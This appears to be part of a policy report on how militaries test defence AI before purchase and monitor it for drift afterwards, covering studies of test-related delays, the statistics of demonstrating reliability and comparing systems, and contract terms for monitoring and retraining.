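DoD has examined whether testing delays programmes several times, mostly for conventional weapons. In 2011 its chief weapons buyer and chief tester reported on a review of 40 late programmes, described in two news reports, *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) and a summary by ExecutiveGov. DoD's operational test office later analysed 115 late programmes (DOT&E, 2014). The Government Accountability Office's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examined disputes between the test office and the armed services.

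| Analysis | Programmes | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 review | 40 with significant delays | Faults discovered in testing delayed 37. Testing itself delayed 7, and was never the main cause |
| DOT&E | 115 that ran at least six months late | Problems in conducting tests contributed to 26 delays (23%) |
| GAO | 454 that the test office oversaw from 2010 to 2014 | Service officials reported significant disputes over testing in 42 (9%) |

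The Patriot PAC-3 missile programme shows the same pattern. Its full production was delayed by at least 17 years, the longest Army delay listed at the start of DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), a draft update. DOT&E recorded faults found in operational testing as one of the causes, but no problems in conducting the tests.

The test office stood to benefit from these findings, though GAO, which is independent of DoD, also found only limited increases in cost and delay. A more serious problem is how to classify a delay. If testers find that a drone performs badly in haze and the programme spends a year fixing it, the analysts attribute the delay to the fault, but a commander who would have used the drone on clear days might attribute it to the rule that the fault be fixed first. The figures are good evidence that testers seldom waste much time, but they cannot show whether officials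 were right to insist on each repair.

We can also learn little from them about AI that changes every few months. A three-month test adds only 5% to the length of a five-year aircraft programme. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, the same test would always leave users at least one version behind.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, agreed with advocates of speed in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) that DoD's testing milestones suit software badly. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers often work one after another when they could share a single test. But the board also found that rushing can cause delay. Some hypersonic missile programmes skipped tests of individual parts and went straight to trials of the complete weapon, most of which failed. According to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing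 Benefits*, GAO found that programmes that started production before they finished testing sometimes had to alter equipment they had already built.

The board's best example of fast testing is Kessel Run, an Air Force software programme for planning air operations. It places testers alongside developers and delivers an update to one of its applications every 3.3 hours on average. Its managers sometimes release software before formal testing is complete and fix the faults that users report. The board describes this work as not safety-critical, so the example doesn't justify doing the same with a weapon.

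For AI, the board suggested choosing test methods according to how fast a system must change. Existing tests are generally adequate for software that recognises tanks, because tanks and cameras change slowly. Software for countering roadside bombs may need an update within hours, so most of the testing has to be automated, with a person reviewing the results. When electronic warfare systems adapt during a battle, people have no time to test each change. Developers have to test limits on the system's behaviour beforehand, and the system should warn operators when it encounters something unlike its training data.

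Some delays come from underfunded test sites. The board found $6.5 billion of unfunded construction work at the sites, which would take 65 years to complete at about $100 million a year. Waiving a test does not reduce that backlog for the programmes that still need the sites. The board also advised DoD to keep its existing test oversight structure, because it expected reorganisation to create new problems and save little time. However, it had considered merging offices and did not assess a staff cut like the one Hegseth made nine months later.

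### Combining speed with responsible procurement

Goussac and Boulanin argue that states do not have to choose between speed and responsible AI. They found states trying to buy faster by working more closely with suppliers, improving products in repeated small steps, and experimenting with new forms of assurance. Each could support careful buying if officials organise it well. By talking to a supplier, for example, officials can learn that a cheaper product without AI would do the job.

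They also want states to remain able to test suppliers' claims independently, and to publish acceptable error rates, confidence levels and test methods. Publishing these might save time. A supplier that knows from the start that its detector must find 85% of boats in haze can collect hazy images early, and is less likely to discover at acceptance that the detector falls short. Khlaaf and West also want limits set in advance, though they would give the public and its representatives much more say in setting them.

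This middle position has few examples to support it. DoD's Replicator programme, launched in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. DoD said that its rules on responsible AI still applied, but Goussac and Boulanin could not tell from public documents how it reconciled those rules with the timetable. They had the same difficulty with the UK's 2024 procurement reforms, which cap digital programmes at three years and favour fielding a basic version early. Their study shows that careful procurement could be fast, but it does not show that any state has yet achieved both.

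### Comparing the harm from untested and late systems

Both sides accept that people can die because a system was untested or because it arrived late. They disagree about which causes more deaths, and an invented example shows what the answer depends on.

A navy has a new detector for life rafts. If it works, it will save 2 lives a month. There is a 20% chance that it has a serious fault, in which case it will cause 5 deaths a month, because crews will stop searching areas that it wrongly marks as empty. Six months of testing would reveal the fault.

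expected cost of waiting = chance that it works × lives saved per month × months of testing = 0.8 × 2 × 6 = 9.6 lives

expected cost of fielding it untested = chance of a fault × lives lost per month × months until someone notices = 0.2 × 5 × months = 1 life for each month the fault goes unnoticed

If the navy would take a year to notice the fault in service, fielding the detector untested would lead to 12 deaths, and testing is the better choice. If it would notice within three months, fielding would lead to only 3 deaths, and waiting is worse. Shortening the test to two months would reduce the deaths from waiting to 3.2, making testing better unless the navy noticed faults very quickly.

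Neither Hegseth in his strategy nor Khlaaf and West in their paper estimate these quantities. The delay studies do not show how likely a fault is either. Testers found faults in 37 of the 40 programmes reviewed in 2011, but the reviewers had chosen those programmes because they were late. DoD could collect better evidence by recording every AI test that its new board waives and what happens to each system afterwards.

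Whether testing is worth the delay also depends on the system. If a chatbot drafts routine letters badly, its users will probably notice within days and little harm will follow, so an agency can sensibly field it first and correct it later. A faulty target-recognition system could kill people before anyone noticed the fault, so six months of testing might be worthwhile even if the chance of a fault were only 1 or 2%.

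## How many tests it takes to show that failures are rare

The life-raft calculation assumed that six months of testing would reveal a serious fault. Whether it would depends on how often the fault causes a failure and how many trials the navy can run. The drone's haze warning, for example, worked in 48 of 50 trials. Testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 12% of the time. Even 50 successes in 50 trials would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

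### The failure-free test

The simplest way to show that failures are rare is to run a fixed number of trials and accept the system only if it never fails. Let R be the reliability the buyer requires, in the engineering sense of the probability that the system works on any one trial. If the trials are independent, a system with exactly that reliability gets through n of them without a failure with probability Rⁿ, and a worse system is less likely to. The buyer wants an inadequate system to have at most a 1 − C chance of passing, where C is the confidence level. So Rⁿ must be no greater than 1 − C, which gives

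n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is 298.1, so the buyer needs 299 trials without a failure.

| Required reliability | Trials at 80% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

An official can estimate the figures in the 95% column by dividing 3 by the acceptable failure rate. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more trials, but cutting the acceptable failure rate to a tenth requires ten times as many.

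At 95% confidence, a system that falls short of the requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement, because that chance also depends on what share of the systems on offer meet it.

A failure-free test is also hard on good systems. A system with 99.9% reliability has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials, although it is far better than the buyer's requirement of 99%. The buyer can allow one failure by choosing n so that

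Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C.

This raises the number of trials from 299 to 473, and the better system's chance of passing rises from 74% to 92%.

### Independent trials in the conditions of use

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that testers draw them at random from the conditions of use. Suppose a ship detector makes no mistakes on 300 images, 30 from each of 10 flights. If the light and weather on a flight make the detector succeed or fail on all 30 images together, the test amounts to only 10 trials. Ten trials without a failure show a reliability of at least 74% at 95% confidence, compared with 99% for 300 independent images. Most real test sets probably fall between these extremes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this with a separate probability that one failure will follow another.

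Evaluators of language models often make the same mistake by asking a question several times and counting each answer as a new trial. Research cited in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, found that the correct standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in a score, can then be more than three times as large as those usually reported. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, an evaluator whose reported standard error is three times too small needs about nine times as much data to reach the reported precision.

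Even independent questions may not represent the buyer's work. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second figure is more uncertain because another set might have been harder. They tested their methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on similar questions in general. A buyer usually cares about the second comparison, because the questions the model gets in service will differ from those in the test.

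The formula does not hold when an adversary can choose the inputs. A detector might pass 29,956 trials on randomly chosen boats and still miss every boat painted with a particular pattern. If smugglers discover the pattern, they control how often it appears, so the detector's failure rate in testing is a poor predictor of its failure rate in service.

### Comparing two systems

Comparing two suppliers often takes more trials than checking one system against a minimum. Suppose one detector truly finds 92% of ships and another 90%. The buyer wants no more than a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the real difference (the power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, each detector needs about

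n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials, or about 3,200 here. The gap matters most because the formula squares it. A five-point gap, between 95% and 90%, needs only about 430 trials per system, while a one-point gap between 91% and 90% needs about 13,500.

Testing both detectors on the same images can reduce the number of images needed. Only the images that one detector gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the two disagree on 6% of images, about 1,200 shared images are enough to detect the two-point gap.

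Small gaps between models' scores can remain uncertain even in very large tests. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. After he corrected for the 36 comparisons between models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points) were not statistically significant. He had only the overall scores, so he could not account for which questions each model answered correctly. With that information, he might have found fewer uncertain gaps, but not more.

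### Showing that AI is at least as good as people

The same arithmetic applies when a team has to show that AI is at least equivalent to the people it replaces, a standard that JSP 936 sometimes allows. In the earlier example, human planners produced four dangerous routes in 1,000 journeys and the AI produced three. That difference could easily be luck. If the true rates were 0.4% and 0.3%, the team would need about 43,000 journeys from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI was safer, even if it tested only for improvement.

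A small test that finds "no significant difference" between people and an AI is weak evidence that they perform equally well. If people get 90% of cases right and the AI only 80%, a test with 50 cases each will find no significant difference about seven times in ten.

A better method is a non-inferiority test, in which the buyer states in advance how much worse than people the AI may be. If the margin is two percentage points and the true accuracy of both people and the AI is 90%, the team needs about 2,800 cases from each. If the AI's true accuracy is 92%, about 630 are enough. With no margin, an AI exactly as accurate as people has only a 5% chance of passing, however many cases the team tests. The buyer therefore has to decide whether two more mistakes in every 100 cases would be acceptable, which they probably would not be for dangerous routes.

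The human figure has its own uncertainty. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, calls for statistically robust human baselines. It also advises evaluators to consider whether a test has enough questions to detect the differences they care about, but it does not cover how to interpret results. In September 2026 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, asked organisations that buy AI, among others, which gaps in testing it should tackle first. Crick (2026) comments in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that prospective users need to know how uncertain a test result is and how far it applies in their own setting.

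### Why the winner's score is too high

When a buyer picks the highest score from a large field, that score is probably due partly to luck. If 100 systems are all truly 90% accurate and each is tested on its own 500 cases, chance alone spreads their scores around 90% with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 93.4%. A system that was truly 91% accurate would usually score lower than the highest-scoring of them. The UK's AI Model Arena could face this problem if many of its entrants are closely matched.

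Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much the rankings and top scores on public leaderboards depend on the particular tasks in each test. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks and ranked the systems again. On one test of 173 AI systems with 500 software tasks, two systems tied for first with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had raised this score by 0.9 percentage points. The test could not reliably tell apart the 13 systems in the leading group. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9 points attributed to luck.

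Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks. Inflation on the software test was much smaller than in the invented example, probably because the systems differed more in ability and all attempted the same tasks. Keeping the test secret does not prevent this inflation, because it comes from chance rather than cheating. Using four times as many tasks roughly halves it.

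The cheaper remedy is to retest the finalists on fresh cases. The lucky winner in the invented example would then score 90% on average. However, if officials retest five equally good finalists on 500 new cases each and again pick the highest score, some of the bias will return, because the highest of the five scores will average about 91.6%. If the contract needs an unbiased figure, officials should choose the winner first and then test it on cases that were not used to choose it.

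### The limits of testing ultra-reliable systems

Engineers met these limits long before modern AI, in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. The software's inputs arrive unpredictably, so engineers can treat its failures as random events. A system that just met the target would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would therefore take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

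Butler and Finelli also examined two ways round the problem. The first was to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The second was to run several separately written programs and use the output that most of them agree on. If their failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 times would fail together only once in a million times. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

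*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least that safe, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing the improvement with 95% confidence and 80% power would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet.

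Even these figures were optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treated the death rate for human drivers as exactly known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so self-driving cars would have to beat a rate that could change during the test.

Bishop's online reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), pointed out that developers could count crashes instead of deaths. Because crashes are far more common, he estimated that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. A navy could similarly count late haze warnings as well as missed ones. But a low crash rate is good evidence of a low death rate only if self-driving cars' crashes are no deadlier than human drivers' crashes. Bishop thought seat belts and air bags would still protect occupants. However, a car that failed to detect pedestrians might have few crashes but kill someone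 in most of them.

Most defence AI does not need to be as reliable as an aircraft's flight controls. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, which is feasible for a detector that a computer can run on stored images overnight. Finding 3,000 independent, correctly labelled scenes is likely to be harder than running the trials.

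### Simulation and prior evidence

Developers can use simulation to run trials that would be too slow or dangerous in reality. Waymo, a self-driving car company, had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, compared with about 20 million driven on public roads. Simulated trials measure how reliable a system is in the simulator, so their value depends on how closely the simulator matches reality. If testers repeat 299 simulated trials at sea and every outcome matches the simulator's, they can be 95% confident that the simulator is wrong in less than 1% of cases. They still cannot use the simulator alone to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, because the simulator's errors could be a hundred times more common than that.

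RAND's calculation ignored everything known about the car before it reached the road, such as the results of checks on its emergency braking. Bayesian statistics can take such evidence into account. A Bayesian tester starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with each test result. But a precise prior may contain assumptions that nobody can defend, and when failures are rare, those assumptions can determine the conclusion.

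Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal g. The calculation then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. Roughly, the failure rate is either exactly g or just above the highest acceptable rate p. After n trials without a failure,

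confidence that the rate is acceptable = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the navy wants 95% confidence that the haze warning fails no more than 1% of the time, and its designers aimed for 0.1%.

| Confidence before testing that the designers met their goal | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

For comparison, the ordinary formula requires 299 trials. Strong earlier evidence therefore greatly reduces the number needed, while weak evidence leads a cautious assessor to ask for more. But a team that was already 95% confident would need no trials. An official should ask where the starting confidence level came from, especially if the supplier chose it.

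For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million miles without a death would be enough for an assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than people. An assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million. Their method also requires much more evidence than RAND's after failures, about 79 billion miles rather than 5 billion in an example with 43 deaths. One of the co-authors later wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, that strong claims "remain hard to prove".

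### Stopping a test early

Testers can also save trials by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the answer is clear, but doing this with an ordinary test raises the chance of a wrong conclusion. Suppose a team plans 299 trials of the haze warning, sees one failure and extends the test to 473, the number needed when one failure is allowed. Either number is correct if the team commits to it from the start. But a warning with exactly 99% reliability now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Similarly, a tester who compares two equally good systems at five evenly spaced points, using a 5% significance level each time, has about a 14% chance of wrongly declaring a winner.

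Sequential tests correct for these repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one. With five checks, one common method uses a significance level of about 1.6% each time, which keeps the overall risk at 5%. Other methods, called anytime-valid, keep the risk below the chosen level no matter when the tester stops, as *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains. These would suit a buyer who doesn't know in advance how often anyone will check the results.

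*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied sequential testing to results from 206 models that handle images and text. Testers could use 80% fewer questions if they accepted a score accurate to within 2.5 percentage points. When two models differed by more than two points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the work. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically needed the full set of questions. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also warns that comparing models with similar scores may require almost the whole benchmark. Leading suppliers' models often have similar scores, so sequential testing may save buyers the least work when they compare these models, which is the comparison that matters most.

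Sequential tests also cannot justify accepting a system after fewer trials than the failure-free formula requires. Any rule that accepts the haze warning after fewer than 299 perfect trials gives a 99% reliable warning more than a 5% chance of passing. Sequential tests save trials by rejecting bad systems early. If the warning fails 5% of the time, testers will see the first failure after about 20 trials on average, and can send it back to the supplier without running the rest.

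### Stress tests and limits on use

A stress test concentrates on likely failures, so it can expose a weakness that randomly chosen trials would miss. Suppose the haze warning fails 10% of the time at dusk and 0.1% of the time in daylight, and that dusk accounts for 5% of the haze the drone meets. Only about 15 of 299 randomly chosen trials would take place at dusk, so testers would probably see one or two failures and might not recognise the pattern. In 100 trials at dusk, they would see about ten failures.

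As with red-teaming, the failure rate in a stress test is not the failure rate in service. If testers ran half their trials at dusk, the warning would fail about 5% of the time. To estimate its failure rate in service, they have to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.6%.

Statisticians use a more general form of this correction, importance sampling, to study rare accidents with fewer trials. Both methods require testers to know how common each condition is, and neither covers conditions that nobody thought to test.

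The navy could instead forbid the drone to fly at dusk, which would reduce the warning's failure rate from 0.6% to 0.1% and give testers fewer conditions to cover. Limiting where and when a system may operate is often the most practical way to make a strong claim about its reliability. Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about farm and industrial vehicles in restricted areas, for which a less demanding target may be acceptable. An assessor with strong prior evidence could show a failure rate below one per 1,000 miles with fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles.

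The restriction then becomes part of the system and needs testing too. A clock can very reliably keep the drone on the ground at dusk. Keeping it out of haze is harder, because the navy would have to rely on a sensor that may fail to detect the haze. The buyer also gives up whatever the drone could have done in the excluded conditions.

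## Whether test results still hold after delivery

However many trials a system passes, the results apply only to the version and conditions tested. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that did badly when conditions changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at first on images of a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but reported 90% confidence in its answers.

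Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and worried more about the program's confidence than its errors. An analyst might double-check an answer marked as uncertain, but this program gave no sign that its answers were uncertain. The case is limited evidence because the program was experimental and Simpson gave only round figures. The viewing angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so his account does not show which caused the failure. Models have improved a great deal since then, but armed forces still often have many images of a target from one angle and few from any other.

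Drift is a change in performance after delivery, and new sensors are only one cause. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) gives an example in which an enemy covers its anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. The unchanged model in a fighter aircraft, which has learned to treat vegetation as background, then stops detecting the batteries.

Retraining changes the model and may make it worse at things it used to do well. The supplier can change a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, while the buyer's own software stays the same. Sometimes the buyer changes models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that DoD was about to replace the models behind all its classified AI work. Test results for the old models are weak evidence of how their replacements will perform.

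### Detecting drift when the right answers are unknown

The navy can count the boats the drone misses in an acceptance test because people have already labelled every image. It can't do this in service, so it has to look for drift indirectly.

The cheapest method is to compare the inputs in service with those in the acceptance test. Suppose one-sixth of the test images were hazy, but half of the images in autumn are. One common measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

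½ × (|5/6 − 1/2| + |1/6 − 1/2|) = 1/3.

A third of the images would have to change category for the two sets to match. The navy can therefore estimate, without labelling new images, that average recall has fallen from 90% to 76%, as it did when smugglers made half their trips in haze. The estimate assumes that boats are as common in haze as in clear weather, and that recall within each kind of weather has not changed.

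Comparing inputs can miss an adversary's changes. If boats appear in only 1% of images and smugglers repaint every hull, the other 99% of images stay the same, so the distance between the old and new inputs cannot exceed 0.01. The method can also raise a false alarm, for example when a new camera makes every image brighter without affecting recall.

Another method is to have people label a sample of the model's outputs. Checking only the alarms measures precision but not recall, because the missed ships are in images that raised no alarm. The ship detector in the first example missed 10 ships among 9,712 tiles without an alarm. If an analyst labelled 500 of those tiles at random, the sample would contain about 0.5 missed ships on average. If recall fell from 90% to 50%, that average would rise only to 2.6, and the analyst would still have a 7% chance of finding none. The analyst could concentrate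 on tiles that almost raised an alarm, but would then overlook ships in tiles that the model scored as very unlikely to contain one.

The navy can also track calibration by comparing the model's stated confidence with how often it is right, which can expose a large failure quickly. If the Air Force had checked 20 answers that its program gave with 90% confidence, it would have expected 18 to be right and found about five. Tracking only average confidence requires no labels, but it would not have revealed this failure. Checking the calibration of alarms also does not help with boats that never trigger one.

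For a hosted model, the buyer can rerun the acceptance test at intervals. A changed score would suggest that the supplier had altered something, but the test cannot detect changes in the outside world because its images stay the same.

### Evidence from systems in service

No armed force appears to have published a measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how much a fielded model's accuracy declined. Most recent public evidence is about whether anyone is checking for such declines.

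DoD had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each. Three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases cannot show how common this uncertainty is across all 378, and an unsure respondent may work on a system that somebody else monitors. Still, if the people responsible for a system do not know who is monitoring it, a warning may well reach them late.

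The DoD office that oversees responsible AI is poorly placed to address the gap because it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

In its April 2026 review of AI purchases, GAO found that DoD and three civil agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their contracts, including which testing terms had worked. A programme that wrote a good monitoring clause therefore had no regular way to pass it on to others. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

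### The gaps in DoD's rules for buying software

Lugo and Davis examined whether DoD's Software Acquisition Pathway would lead a programme to plan for drift. Their hypothetical programme is for a system that combines optical images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The system runs on computers near the front line that are often disconnected. For comparison, they applied the same rules to ordinary flight-planning software.

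They examined the documents a team must prepare before development, including its strategies for testing, acquisition and product support, which covers maintenance. They rated the rules' support for each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting programme | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Advice specific to AI is outside the core rules |
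| Data | Partial | No minimum standard for labels or for the data needed to retrain |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Monitoring and updates | Partial | No set triggers for retraining or fresh approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required review that people can override the system |

Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget supports contract terms for continued testing, preferably on data that the agency controls, and for standards that a new version must meet before deployment. But no monitoring rule defines how much the inputs must change to count as drift, or how far performance can fall before somebody has to act. Lugo and Davis warn that a team might therefore treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs.

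The traceability gap makes drift harder to fix. If an update performs badly, a team with no record of the exact data, settings and model used in the previous release cannot confidently restore that release.

The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, which is good evidence that the gaps come from AI rather than from weak software rules in general. However, the study covers only planning. Lugo and Davis want DoD to require every AI programme's product support strategy to define its triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and fresh approval.

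### What the contract needs to settle

In the UK, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires teams to monitor both the system's performance and its surroundings, at a rate that suits the context. But it only recommends considering long-term support and access to data, algorithms and models in contracts, so the supplier may have no duty to help with the monitoring.

The proposals from CSIS would put most of the missing terms into the contract. For a smuggler-spotting drone that the navy allows to fly in haze, the terms might look like this:

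| Term | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The drone found 90% of boats in the acceptance test (97% in clear weather and 55% in haze) |
| Monitoring rate | The navy compares the weather with the test data after every flight, and sends its own boats past the drone 100 times a month |
| Triggers | If the drone misses 18 of the 100 boats, the navy investigates. If it misses 30, the navy grounds it |
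| Owner | A named officer decides within 14 days whether to retrain the model |
| Funding | The contract reserves money each year for test boats, labelling and retraining |
| Updates | Retraining on new images from the same waters requires a short test. A new sensor, region or type of model requires the full one |

The baseline can come partly from the system's first weeks of live use. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a proposal for UK public services, uses the example of a system that sorts incoming letters. The department records the mix of letters and the system's accuracy during those weeks, then sets the levels at which staff are alerted. This is sensible because live inputs may differ from test data. But if the system performs badly from the start, the department could record poor performance as normal, so it should keep the acceptance score for comparison.

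CSIS would also let events trigger a retraining decision, including operators' reports of incidents and major changes in the operating environment. These could reveal problems that a monthly test misses, such as those caused by a new way of painting boats. CSIS would put the Responsible AI Senior Officers in charge of routine retraining decisions and refer larger changes to more senior officials. The officers would need technical help, since they do not test systems themselves.

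CSIS warns that monitoring will come to depend on goodwill unless funding is reserved for it. It also wants suppliers to give a minimum period of notice before they withdraw or materially change a service. For a hosted model, that period should give the buyer at least enough time to rerun its tests.

### Choosing the trigger

The limit of 18 missed boats is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the drone's true recall is still 90%, it will miss 10 of the 100 boats on average, but it will sometimes miss more by chance.

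| | Investigate at 15 missed boats | Investigate at 18 missed boats |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if recall stays at 90% | 60% | 11% |
| Chance of an alert in a given month, if recall falls to 85% | 54% | 24% |
| Chance of an alert in a given month, if recall falls to 76% | 99% | 94% |

Either limit would probably catch the fall to 76% that frequent haze would cause. The lower limit is much better at catching a small decline, but with it the navy would probably investigate a healthy drone at least once a year. That may be worth it if investigations cause little disruption, but if each one grounds the drone for a month, officers may start to ignore the alerts.

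The navy could also add up the results over three months and investigate if the drone misses 43 or more of 300 boats. A drone with 85% recall would then trigger an investigation about 65% of the time, compared with 56% for three separate monthly checks that each trigger at 18 missed boats. The chance of a false alarm over the three months would fall from 3% to 1%. The navy can use the monthly rule to catch sudden failures and the three-month rule to catch slow declines, although together they would cause slightly more false alarms than either alone.

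How often the system is checked matters as much as the limit. As in the life-raft example, people can die while a fault goes unnoticed, and even a perfect monthly check can leave one undetected for almost a month. The test boats also have to go out in the same weather as the smugglers, because a hundred passes on sunny days would show 97% recall however badly the drone performed in haze.

### Retesting after an update

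When a trigger leads to retraining, the team must decide how much of the original testing to repeat. The Ministry of Defence requires the team to test old behaviours as well as new ones, because a model can lose existing abilities while learning new ones. Suppose retraining on hazy images raises the drone's recall in haze from 55% to 80% but lowers it in clear weather from 97% to 92%. Average recall across the original mix of weather stays at 90%. An official who compared only the averages would see no change, even though the drone would now be worse for a unit that almost always flies in clear weather.

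In the case of the camouflaged missile batteries, the air force would want a retrained model before the next day's mission. The European Defence Agency thinks repeating every stage of the original approval could take too long. It recommends incremental qualification, in which engineers test the updated model in controlled conditions and then introduce it gradually into live missions. It wants the authorities that approve military systems to help decide how to balance safety against mission needs.

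CSIS proposes shorter tests for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operating conditions, and full testing for new kinds of model, new operating conditions and changes to the level of risk. This distinction is useful but can be hard to apply, as the camouflage example shows. The air force's update would seem routine because the fresh data comes from the same region, but a model that has just learned to associate vegetation with missile batteries might start reporting ordinary bushes as targets. To catch this, the short test would have to include plenty of harmless vegetation, and a team working overnight might not think to include it.

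Routine updates can also add up to a large change. If the contract allows each update to lose one percentage point of recall compared with the previous version, ten updates could lower the drone's recall from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. The contract should therefore require every update to be compared with the original acceptance score, separately for each important condition.

### Monitoring classified and disconnected systems

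Some defence systems are very hard to monitor continuously. A drone may have no connection during a mission, and its computer may have little power to spare for checking its own performance. Only people with the right clearance can label secret images. The supplier may not be allowed to see the failures it is supposed to fix.

These objections are strong against sending every output to a central team in real time, but weaker against periodic checks. JSP 936 requires only periodic checks where these suit the context. The drone can store its alerts and a random 1% of its other images, and analysts can examine them after it lands. Test boats need no connection either. For classified systems, the navy can run the tests itself if the contract gives it the model, the test software and the right to use them. CSIS also suggests that the Ministry of Defence hire accredited outside firms to monitor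 systems independently of their suppliers, which would help if those firms had staff with security clearance.

Some safeguards can run on the drone itself. The European Defence Agency expects AI to shift more assurance work from development to operation, through features such as automatic fail-safes. A simple check might warn the operator when images become much hazier than those in the acceptance test. This check would use far less computing power than a second detection model, but it would not detect that smugglers had repainted their boats.

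Periodic checks work less well for systems that rarely return. If enemy air defences shoot down a drone, its stored images are lost, and data from the surviving drones may make the system look more reliable than it is. Single-use weapons leave even less evidence. The buyer can regularly test samples of these weapons from its stock against current targets, as armed forces already do with ammunition. These tests can show that a model is outdated, but only if the buyer knows what the enemy's equipment looks like now.

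## What the indicators leave out

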